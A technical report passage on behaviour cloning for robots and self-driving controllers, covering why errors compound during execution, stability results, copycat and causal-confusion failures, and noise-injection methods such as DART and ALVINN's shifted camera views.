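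An obvious response is to round the actions, for example by sorting turn rates into 256 bins and treating each bin as a discrete action. The policy can then match the teacher's bin, but rounding leaves a small error in the action, and the outcome depends on whether the robot's motion amplifies that error. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the errors grow no faster than polynomially when the robot's dynamics are stable and the policy meets a probabilistic smoothness condition, which some rounding schemes violate.

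### What happens to one millimetre

Suppose the wheeled robot is 1 mm to the left of the teacher's path, and the policy's reaction increases the deviation by 20% at every step. After 50 steps, the robot is 1 mm × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9.1 m, from the path. If the reaction instead reduces the deviation by 20% at every step, the robot ends up about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre from the path. Both policies can have the same held-out error because the recordings contain no state 1 mm to the left of the path.

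A real controller also makes a new error at each step. If every step adds another 1 mm, the shrinking deviations add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which never exceeds 5 mm, while the growing ones add up to about 45 m after 50 steps. Better training helps little against this growth, because halving all the errors delays the same failure by less than four steps.

### Stability

In the setting of Simchowitz and colleagues, the next state is a fixed function f of the current state x and the action u. They call f *exponentially stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

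‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + C·Σ_{k≤t} ρ^{t−k}·‖u_k − u′_k‖.

The first term on the right is the effect of starting in different places, which is multiplied by ρ at each step. The second term is the effect of each difference in the actions, which shrinks at the same rate. If a deviation shrinks by 20% per step, for example, then C = 1 and ρ = 0.8.

A robot is stable in *open loop* if this holds when its actions are fixed in advance. An arm whose low-level motor controller pulls it towards a commanded position usually qualifies, because it returns after a nudge. A two-wheeled balancing robot doesn't, because it falls over. A robot is stable in *closed loop* if the same property holds when a teacher or policy chooses each action in response to the robot's state. A robot might be stable in closed loop under the teacher but unstable under the learned policy.

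If the closed loop with the learned policy is stable, the execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error on the teacher's states, where L is the maximum rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. For C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1, the factor is 15 at any horizon. But the learner can't check whether the loop is stable, because it has no data on how the robot responds to the learner's own reactions.

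### The exponential lower bound

The theorem's assumptions seem to favor the learner. The robot is stable both in open loop and in closed loop with the teacher. The teacher is deterministic, its actions vary smoothly with the state, and the recordings contain no noise. The learner gets n demonstrations, but it isn't given f and can't try out the robot or query the teacher.

The restriction is that the policy it returns must be *simple*. The policy's action may depend only on the current state, the average action must vary smoothly with that state, and any randomness must have the same distribution in every state. A smooth neural network that outputs one action per state is simple in this sense.

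Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are families of such tasks on which some method brings the error on the teacher's states down to about ε_n = n^(−s/k). Here s and k are whole numbers, fixed in advance, that determine how hard the teacher's actions are to learn. Yet for every method that returns simple policies, at least one task in the family has an expected execution error of at least a constant times

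min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(M·L²)},

where L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 at 50 steps and about 40 billion at 500, so on long tasks the cap on the right takes over.

If s = k, then ε_n = 1/n. Below the cap, lengthening the task by 100 steps multiplies the bound by about 130, so offsetting the increase takes about 130 times as many demonstrations. In the favourable discrete case, the required number of demonstrations didn't depend on the horizon.

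The bound holds for any use of the demonstrations, including behaviour cloning, methods that infer the teacher's goal from the recordings, and methods that already know the cost function. A second theorem shows that large errors occur with a probability that doesn't shrink as the data or the horizon grows, so a few rare runs don't account for the damage.

### Two robots with identical recordings

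The core of the proof is a pair of robots that are impossible to tell apart from demonstrations. Let x be the robot's sideways deviation and y a second coordinate, with one action for each, u and v. For one permitted choice of the construction's parameter, the two robots and their teachers are:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
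| Teacher's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Teacher's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Each teacher removes any sideways deviation in a single step, so recoverability is excellent. Both robots are also stable if left alone. In Robot 1, x by itself would grow 40% per step, but the link between x and y prevents this runaway growth.

If the demonstrations start with x = 0, both teachers choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, x stays at zero, and y shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The two teachers' recordings are identical and contain no information about how u should depend on x.

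A smooth policy is almost linear close to zero, so one that copies the recordings has approximately the form u = ax − 0.6y there, for some number a. The next x is then (1.4 + a)x on Robot 1 and (a − 0.9)x on Robot 2. The deviation shrinks on Robot 1 only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and on Robot 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the deviation grow 15% per step on either robot, so 1 mm becomes more than a metre in 50 steps. Using the other robot's teacher multiplies the size of the deviation by 2.3 at each step.

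Doing nothing would be safe on both robots, but then the learner wouldn't be copying the teacher's −0.6y term, which the demonstrations plainly show. That term cancels the link from y back to x that kept Robot 1 stable, so the learner makes Robot 1 unstable by correctly imitating the part of the teacher's behavior it has seen.

To push the learner off x = 0, the full construction adds a second group of starting states, where the teacher's action is a function too complicated to learn exactly from finitely many samples. The learner's small error there becomes a sideways deviation one step later. The teacher makes no such error, so its recordings never contain the deviation.

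All this depends on the learner not being given f, which specifies the robot. With f, it could discard every policy that is unstable on that robot. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this would avoid the problem, though the computation might be slow.

### Diffusion policies, action chunking and a simulation

Policies that aren't simple can sometimes avoid this failure. Consider a one-dimensional robot that multiplies its deviation x by either 1.2 or −1.2 at each step before adding the action u. The learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between u = 1.2x and u = −1.2x cancels the deviation within two steps. At worst, a deviation of 1 mm grows to 2.4 mm and then drops to zero. A policy with memory can determine the sign from the robot's first response.

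Tossing a coin between the two actions at every step also usually works. After 10 steps the chance of still being off course is 1 in 1,024, but in that case the deviation is over 6 m. This is why Simchowitz and colleagues can prove only a weaker lower bound for policies whose randomness varies with the state. In that bound, the error still grows exponentially at first, but levels off at a threshold that falls with more data, though more slowly than the training error.

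These are thought experiments, but two popular methods also fall outside the definition of a simple policy. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into an action suited to the current state. People usually use one to handle the pillar problem, because it can pick left or right where a squared-error policy would average them. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy uses a new observation.

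Simchowitz and colleagues tried both on a four-dimensional version of their hard system. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations, in five separate training runs, and ran it for up to 32 steps from 16 starting points. They measured the largest deviation in the direction in which the teacher stays exactly at zero.

The cloned policy's deviation grew rapidly with the horizon. As the policy trained, its held-out error fell while its deviation in execution rose. The diffusion policy did better, especially when it predicted chunks of four or eight actions. But taking random actions or no action did better than every learned policy. The errors from random or no action were larger at first but didn't accumulate, because the robot was stable when left alone.

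The comparison with doing nothing is a bit unfair, since the robot is scored only on staying near a line, not on doing anything useful. But it does show that the instability came from the learned reactions. The researchers designed this system to be hard, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens on ordinary robots.

### When chunking works

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the common rationale for long action chunks, that fewer decisions per run leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound, and treats it as a hypothesis to test. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation based on stability. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to a deviation, so it can't amplify it, and an open-loop stable robot shrinks the deviation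 by itself.

They prove that on such a robot, long enough chunks keep the execution error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The chunks needn't be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. The proof assumes that the policy plans each chunk as if it were steering some stable system, which needn't be the real one. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action gives no protection.

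On this account, chunking should fail on a robot that isn't stable by itself, and it did in simulations by Zhang and colleagues. It was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner without its own low-level controller. On a tool-hanging task, where the policy sent position commands to a robot hand that had such a controller, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. The teacher in that task was a deterministic network and the policy had the full state, so the benefit didn't depend on hidden information or on a teacher who varied between strategies.

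### Unstable robots, longer recordings and spread-out data

For robots that may be unstable in open loop, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every policy, including random or discontinuous ones and those with perfect memory. Some task in the family still gives an execution error of at least a constant times min{2^H · ε_n, 1}, even though the teacher can cancel any deviation. In the proof, each step enlarges the deviation and rotates it in a way the learner can't predict. In a space of many dimensions, any action the learner picks is then almost at right angles to the one it needs.

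The number of dimensions matters because alternating between two actions works only when there are two possibilities. The theorem covers horizons up to ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables, so it applies to a 50-step task only if d is at least 37. It doesn't cover a balancing robot with a few state variables, however unstable the robot is.

Longer demonstrations, even infinitely long ones, don't help in any of these constructions. In the pair of robots above, x is zero at every step of a recording, so no step helps to determine a.

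Data that spread out around the teacher's path do help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrated states have a smooth enough density in all directions, the teacher and the learner are both smooth, and the teacher's closed loop is stable, even if the robot itself is unstable. The execution error is then at most the sum of the training error and a small term for the edges of the data, multiplied by a factor proportional to H.

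A tube of radius r around the teacher's path shows why. If the learner's action error is at most r(1 − ρ)/C everywhere in the tube, the robot never leaves it. With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and r = 5 mm, the permitted error is 1 mm, which matches the 5 mm total from the earlier sum. Demonstrations that fill the tube can establish that the error is small throughout it, which is impossible with demonstrations that stay exactly on the path.

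A deterministic teacher driving perfectly may not produce this spread. Varied starting states can produce it, as can disturbing the robot while recording what the teacher intended to do. Zhang and colleagues prove that for smooth systems an equal mixture of clean and disturbed demonstrations is enough, even if the robot is unstable in open loop. The disturbances needn't push the robot equally in every direction, because the learner's errors grow slowly in directions where the disturbances have little effect.

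### What this implies for a teacher's feedback

The construction behind the lower bound for stable robots works only if the learner knows nothing about the dynamics and the demonstrations have no sideways spread near the end of the path. In practice, engineers usually know something about how their robot moves, and a person using a joystick wobbles, which may supply some of the missing coverage. So the theorems show that low held-out error and a stable robot don't guarantee safe execution, but they don't establish that a given robot will fail.

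They do give a reason to want labels in the learner's own states. For the two robots above, a single exact label at any state with x ≠ 0 is enough to tell the teachers apart, because one teacher's action contains −1.4x and the other's 0.9x. The handover argument behind DAgger's guarantee also holds if one measures the size of each error instead of counting disagreements, as the discrete version does. If the teacher would shrink a deviation by 20% per step, a wrong action that pushes the robot 1 mm off course produces later deviations that total at most 5 mm. So if the teacher is stable and the costs are smooth, small action errors in the states the learner reaches guarantee a small total loss.

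But the information doesn't have to come from a teacher. Running the learned policy once from x = 1 mm and recording the next state would distinguish Robot 1 from Robot 2 without a label. Disturbed demonstrations would also work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction with an expert is unnecessary in theory, but they leave open how much it would add in practice.

Labels also have to be accurate, and the way they are collected can make the expert's job harder. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts struggle to give corrections.

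## Trained controllers that predict the teacher well and still fail when run

In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a cloned policy's held-out error fell during training while its deviation in execution rose, but they had designed that system to be hard. Driving is a fairer test because it wasn't designed to make imitation fail. Researchers have trained dozens of driving controllers and compared how well each one predicts the teacher with how well it drives.

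### Prediction error and driving quality

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car through a simulated town from camera images. The teacher was a program that knew the map and the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of data (0.2 to 80 hours of driving). At intervals during training, the researchers measured each network's error on held-out data and had it attempt 25 trips.

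In a new town with new weather, the linear correlation between held-out squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. The calculation excluded the half of the networks with the highest error, which probably lowered the correlation, but a developer would choose from the better half anyway.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Prediction error is averaged over thousands of frames, so a single large mistake in a turn hardly changes it.

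The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers measured error on drives with disturbed steering, and to 0.77 when they added images from two side cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. A side camera sees roughly what the front camera would see if the car had swung off course. So held-out error predicts driving performance much better when the held-out data include states away from the teacher's path.

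The choice of error measure also affects how often the network with the lowest error is the best driver. The researchers tested six design choices in each of two towns, each time comparing networks that differed only in that choice. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of these 12 comparisons. The network with the fewest frames in which the steering was off by more than 10% was the best driver in 10.

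These results are old, and they came from small networks that controlled only the steering. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 versions of a more modern driving network on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. They scored each drive by the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures that had done well in 2018 correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56, and the best of the older measures reached 0.61.

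Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors on frames where the network is unsure, reached a correlation of 0.69. They estimate how unsure the network is by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its predictions vary. When they used disagreement between separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80. This would be expected if the errors that matter come in situations with little training data, though a network can also be unsure for other reasons.

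The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because Aich and colleagues optimized the weights in their measure, and many of the 82 versions are the same network at different stages of training. For a remote-controlled car driving among pedestrians, the ordinary average error in steering and speed tracked the driving score better than their weighted version. Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in the driving score unexplained.

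### The car that doesn't pull away

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), the networks controlled the throttle and brake as well as the steering. Each received one camera image, the car's current speed and an instruction such as "turn left". The researchers also made the test stricter by ending the trip after any serious collision and counting it as a failure.

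The best network in "Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" completed 97% of trips on empty roads in the training town but 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90% and 24%. More data often didn't help. Of the networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the one trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions.

In one common failure, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*, the car stopped and never set off again. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the network learns to associate zero speed with not accelerating. The share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. More hours of competent driving add many frames of waiting at red lights, but no examples of a car that has wrongly stayed put after the light turned green.

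The researchers partly fixed this by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which forces it to learn visual cues such as a clear road ahead. In the new town, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

### Copying, step by step

The inertia problem is a case of a more general fault, which Wen, Lin and colleagues call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). A single camera image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so an engineer gives the policy the last few images too. But the policy can often infer from these what the teacher did a moment ago. For example, if the view hasn't changed, the teacher was probably braking.

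Suppose a teacher brakes until a light turns green and then accelerates, and a recording of this contains 300 decisions. A policy that repeats the teacher's previous action is wrong only at the switch, so it gets 99.7% of decisions right. A policy that looks at the light but misreads it in 2% of frames gets 98% right. The policy that copies the previous action therefore has the lower error in training, and also on held-out recordings, because other recordings from the same teacher are just as repetitive.

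When a policy drives the car itself, the previous action in its input is its own. A policy that copies that action starts with the brake on, so it keeps braking and never leaves the traffic light. The policy that misreads a few frames pulls away a fraction of a second late.

Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated movement tasks, using policies that saw only joint positions at the current and previous steps. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the teacher's. Across the tasks, the more predictable the clone's actions were, the smaller the share of the teacher's reward it earned. Some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving.

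The researchers then trained policies to discard information about the previous action unless it helped to predict the next one. In the hopping task, one version had about ten times the held-out error of the ordinary clone, but its average reward was 683, compared with the clone's 293. The teacher averaged 1,780, so copying the previous action was probably only part of the problem.

Removing the history isn't a reliable fix. In five of the six tasks, the ordinary clone scored higher with two sets of joint positions than with one, because it needed both to estimate speed.

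### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, attribute such failures to mistakes about cause and effect. They imagine a driving network whose camera images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead, so it drives better with less information.

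To test this, they added the previous action to the inputs of policies for three Atari games and two control tasks. In Pong, where the previous action appeared as a number on the screen, the policy's held-out error fell, but so did its score. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

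To fix this, they find out which inputs the teacher actually responds to. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. They then search for the best subset, either by asking the teacher to label states in which different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network on different subsets and comparing the total scores.

On MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, and on the hopping task, both expert labels and whole-run scores identified the right inputs. Expert labels did so with far fewer queries than DAgger needed for a similar reward. In the Atari games, only whole-run scores helped. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a controller performs. A whole-run score is much like a critique, but in these tests it came from the game, not a person.

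Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that most of this is covariate shift caused by feedback, meaning that a policy's actions affect its later inputs. In causal inference, two variables are confounded if observing them together gives a different answer from an experiment that sets one of them at random. Spencer and colleagues found no such difference in de Haan's tests, because the policy could observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited data covering every combination of traffic light and previous action, cloning would learn what the teacher does in each. On this view, the policy copies its previous action because its data is limited or its model can't match the teacher.

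They have some experimental support. With 25 demonstrations on MountainCar, their policies averaged −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against −99.6 for the teacher. So seeing the previous action doesn't necessarily cause copying, even in one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found it. But on Walker2d, the simulated two-legged walker, the average fell from 5,349 to 4,451 when the policy saw its previous action, though the results varied widely. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

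I think the reply is right about the terminology, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. A competent driver doesn't sit at a green light for ten seconds, so ordinary recordings don't contain every combination. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) links the two accounts with the observation that each extra input, such as speed or a past command, makes the data's coverage sparser. Spencer and colleagues also accept that an unobserved common cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

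### Spencer's three regimes

If copying is a form of covariate shift, the remedy depends on how well the demonstrations cover the learner's states. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations, assuming unlimited data for simplicity.

| Regime | Can the policy class match the teacher? | Do the demonstrations reach every state the learner reaches? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough ordinary demonstrations and a flexible enough model |
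| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | The same demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who labels the learner's states |

In the Goldilocks regime, the extra cost of cloning is at most the smaller of H·C·u·ε and H²ε, where C is the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the teacher does, and the other symbols are those of the earlier proofs. For a run of 100 steps with a 0.1% error rate and u = 1, the bound is 0.5 if C is 5. If C is 200, as in the earlier example of a state that the learner reaches in a fifth of its runs, the bound is H²ε = 10, which is no better than before.

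Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE to remove the factor C. In the simplest version, the program runs the current policy in a simulator to find which states it visits. It then weights each recorded state by how often the learner visits it divided by how often the teacher does, retrains the policy and repeats. The weighted error estimates the learner's error on its own states, which DAgger would measure with new labels. The extra cost is then at most H·u times the sum of this error and the error in estimating the weights.

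Reweighting the recordings can't work in the hard regime, because a state missing from them can't be given more weight. Expert labels can fill the gap, but only in states from which the teacher could still recover.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real tasks are in the Goldilocks regime, but their experiments don't test this. They cloned trained networks on standard simulated tasks, using 25 demonstrations each, and found that ordinary cloning left almost no room for improvement:

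| Task | Teacher's average score | Clone's average score |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

They conclude that these benchmarks are in the easy regime, and that some earlier reports of poor cloning reflected weak training or an unsuitable network. This fits the results of Foster and colleagues, whose student network could also reproduce its teacher. Success on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that cloning will work with a human teacher who sees more than the robot's camera does, or that a more complicated method is worth using.

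### Diagnosing a failed controller

Several faults can cause a controller with low held-out error to fail when run, and a teacher's feedback won't fix all of them. The tests below draw on the experiments above and on the causes of failure described at the start of the report.

| Fault | What to look for | What feedback can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Error is low on held-out demonstrations but high on expert labels from the learner's own states. Policies trained from different random starting weights disagree there. | Expert labels and takeovers supply the missing actions. Corrections supply part of them. |
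| Copied actions | Failures cluster where the action should change. The policy's actions are easier to predict from its past actions than the teacher's are. | Expert labels in the learner's states can break the habit, though a change to the inputs or training may be cheaper. |
| Missing information | Error stays high even on the training data, and a larger network doesn't help. A person who sees only the robot's inputs can't do the task either. | Feedback can't replace a sensor. It can only help the policy make better use of what it sees. |
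| Weak model | A different network, a different loss or longer training succeeds on the same recordings. | Labels can direct a limited model towards the states that matter, but it makes sense to try a better model first. |
| Bad demonstrations | The policy imitates the teacher closely, and the teacher's own runs also go badly. | Critiques and corrections can help if the teacher recognises good performance. Labels may repeat the teacher's mistakes. |

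To find out why the car stays stopped at a green light, an engineer can keep the image fixed and change only the speed input. If the policy accelerates at 10 km/h but brakes at zero, whatever the colour of the light, it is relying on speed. If it responds correctly to the light in recorded scenes but not at this junction, poor coverage in the demonstrations is the more likely cause. If the light is outside the camera's view, more labelling will not supply the missing information.

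Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use a similar idea to find misleading inputs without asking the expert anything new. They vary the starting state of a run and prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that the expert uses. They applied it to two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm.

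These faults can occur together. A stalled copier is in a state the teacher never demonstrated, so it also has a coverage problem. High training error may mean that the policy lacks information or that the teacher is inconsistent. Chance in training also matters. In the 2019 driving tests, Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks on the same data with different random seeds, and one tended to hit other cars while the other tended to stop for no reason.

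Wen and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how far expert labels can repair a policy that copies past actions and also lacks information. They hid joint speeds from the learner but not from the trained network that acted as the expert. With 1,000 labels, DAgger came close to the expert in four of the six tasks. On Walker2d it scored 2,170, compared with 592 for the ordinary clone and 2,428 for the expert. But on the hopping task it reached only 1,120 against the expert's 1,780, and on Humanoid it scored only 812 against the expert's 4,963, even after 500,000 labels.

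Feedback that takes less effort to give, such as a good or bad mark, may be enough when there are few actions to choose from. If the stalled car can only brake or accelerate, a bad mark for braking shows that it should accelerate. If the car had to choose an exact throttle setting, a bad mark for one setting wouldn't show which one was right.

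## Experiments with demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries

A teacher who can predict roughly where the learner will go wrong can improve coverage without watching it fail, by including those states in the demonstrations along with the right action for each. The theorem on spread-out demonstrations shows that plain behaviour cloning can then avoid exponential error growth. Engineers were using this method decades before anyone proved the theorem.

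### ALVINN's shifted camera views

Around 1990, a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had five hidden units, and its 30 outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Its developer, Dean Pomerleau, trained it first on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, which took about six hours to produce, and then on examples from a person driving the van.

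In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau pointed out that a network trained only on a person's driving never gets an example of steering back to the middle of the road, because the person stays there. He therefore wrote software that made 14 more images from each camera image, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 m to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off course. The software could do this accurately because he knew the camera's position and angle relative to the ground.

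The software also changed the steering label for each new image. It assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead and calculated the turn that would take the displaced van to the same point. If that point is 10 m straight ahead and the van is 1 m too far to the right, the new label is a left turn with a radius of about 50 m.

After watching a person drive at 4 miles per hour for about five minutes, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had never seen. It drove for up to half a mile at a time, until it reached a dead end or a difficult intersection. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a version that used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 25 cm. ALVINN had reached 55 miles per hour by the time of Pomerleau's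 doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). In the thesis, he called artificial images of rare situations crucial for reliable performance.

Pomerleau got these examples without letting the van leave the road. But the labels for the displaced views came from his formula, not from the driver, so he had to know the right recovery in advance. A little geometry is enough for keeping to a road, but there is no comparable formula for a robot hand that has just knocked over a bottle.

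The shifted views also covered only the errors that Pomerleau had thought of. One of his dirt roads had a ditch along its right side, and the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in the direction it was trained on, but when the van went the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Shifting the training images couldn't have prevented this, because every copy still showed the ditch on the right side of the road.

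### DART: disturbing the teacher's commands

If nobody can write a formula for the recovery, the teacher can demonstrate it. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add random noise to the teacher's commands before they reach the robot, so the robot goes slightly off course and the teacher steers it back. The software records the teacher's original commands, without the added noise.

Too little noise adds no new states, while too much makes the task impossible for the teacher and fills the data with states the learner will never visit. Laskey and colleagues therefore try to make the noise resemble the learner's own errors:

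1. The teacher gives a first batch of demonstrations, with little or no noise.
2. The program trains a policy on them.
3. At each recorded state, the program subtracts the teacher's command from the policy's command to get an error vector e. The average of e·eᵀ is a matrix that contains the typical size of the error in each command and how errors in different commands go together. In their simulations, Laskey and colleagues estimated it from held-out demonstrations.
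4. The program scales this matrix up or down to the total error that the developer expects from the finished policy.
5. The teacher gives another batch of demonstrations with noise drawn from the scaled matrix, and the program retrains the policy on everything collected so far. Steps 3 to 5 can repeat.

For example, if the policy's errors are mostly in the turn rate, the noise will mostly disturb the turn rate. The policy never controls the robot during this process.

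Laskey and colleagues' proof gives the method only weak support. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss on its own executions differs from its loss on the disturbed demonstrations by at most H·√(D/2). Here H is the number of steps, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly the disturbed demonstrations match the learner's own runs. Without noise, a deterministic teacher never takes the learner's wrong actions, so D is infinite. Gaussian noise makes D finite because it makes every action possible. But when D is 2 or more, the bound is at least H, so every policy satisfies it. The proof also assumes that noise doesn't change what the teacher does, which Laskey and colleagues accept may not hold for people.

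The experiments with DART are more persuasive. In four simulated walking and running tasks, the teachers were trained networks, and the learner received only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. DART performed as well as DAgger in all four. Ordinary cloning performed worse on Walker and Humanoid, but it matched both methods on Hopper and HalfCheetah without noise or feedback.

The simulated robot also performed much better during data collection with DART than with DAgger. On Humanoid, DART's noise reduced the teacher's reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the teacher. A real robot that performed as badly as DAgger's policies could damage itself.

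Laskey and colleagues then tested DART with four people who had experience in robotics but not in imitation learning. The four participants taught a Toyota home robot to push boxes and bottles aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a bottle of mustard. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first 10 and the 30 from one condition.

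| Noise in the last 30 demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary cloning) | 49% |
| Three times the measured error variance | 79% |
| Six times the measured error variance | 72% |

All three conditions had the same number of demonstrations, so the trial is good evidence that disturbances make demonstrations more useful. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the strongest noise may have been too much for the human teachers. But the trial had no condition in which people labelled the learner's executions, so we can't tell from it whether noise works as well as feedback when the teacher is human.

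Noise as large as the learner's errors can still miss the states those errors lead to, because noise changes direction at random while a policy tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose each step removes 20% of the robot's deviation, as in the earlier example. A policy that errs by 1 mm to the left at every step will settle 5 mm to the left. Random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 mm will put the robot at least 5 mm to the left in only about 1 of every 740 steps. Tripling the variance, as in the cupboard trial, raises this to about 1 in 24. This may be one reason to use more noise than would match the measured error.

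### Can one round of noise replace feedback?

DART still alternates between training and collecting data. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which the teacher gives all the demonstrations before any training. About half of the demonstrations include noise of a fixed size that is equally strong in every direction. They also studied action chunking, and the two methods suit different robots.

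| | Action chunking | Disturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot under the teacher's control | Must be stable | Must be stable |
| Robot left alone | Must be stable | May be unstable |
| Smoothness | Policies must not react too steeply to a change of state | The dynamics, teacher and learner must also have limited curvature |
| Change to the demonstrations | None | Noise in some of them |
| Bound on squared execution error | A constant times the training error | A constant times H times the training error, divided by the squared noise size |

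In the second bound, stronger noise gives a better guarantee, up to a limit set by the smoothness of the system.

The recorded action has to be the one the teacher intended, without the added noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy on the noisy actions instead, it performed extremely badly.

Under their theory, some demonstrations should also be recorded without noise. Suppose the teacher moves a point straight to a target and holds it there. Without noise, the point stays exactly on the target. Noise that acts in many directions almost never cancels out in all of them, so the point is almost always some distance away. A learner could therefore match every noisy demonstration perfectly and still do the wrong thing at the target, where it will spend most of its time. A single demonstration without noise would reveal the mistake.

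In simulation, this method performed about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and DART, each of which had five rounds of data collection. The noise was strong, about 0.4 per motor on a scale from −1 to 1, and stronger noise generally worked better as long as the robot could tolerate it. On Humanoid, one round of noise was more reliable than either DAgger or DART. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DAgger's poor early executions and to DART concentrating its noise too heavily in some directions.

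This result is the strongest experimental evidence that feedback may be unnecessary, because noise matched or beat expert labels with the same number of runs and without the learner ever executing its policy. But the teacher was a trained network, which responds the same way no matter how often the software pushes the robot off course. A person may get tired, overreact or start to anticipate the disturbances.

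The result seems to conflict with Laskey and colleagues' finding that equal noise in every direction did badly on similar tasks. But their noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every motor command. The strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues used on Humanoid had a total length of 0.25 spread over 17 motors, or about 0.06 each. If the two groups used the same command scale, the earlier noise was about 16 times as strong, so its size may explain the failure better than its being equal in every direction.

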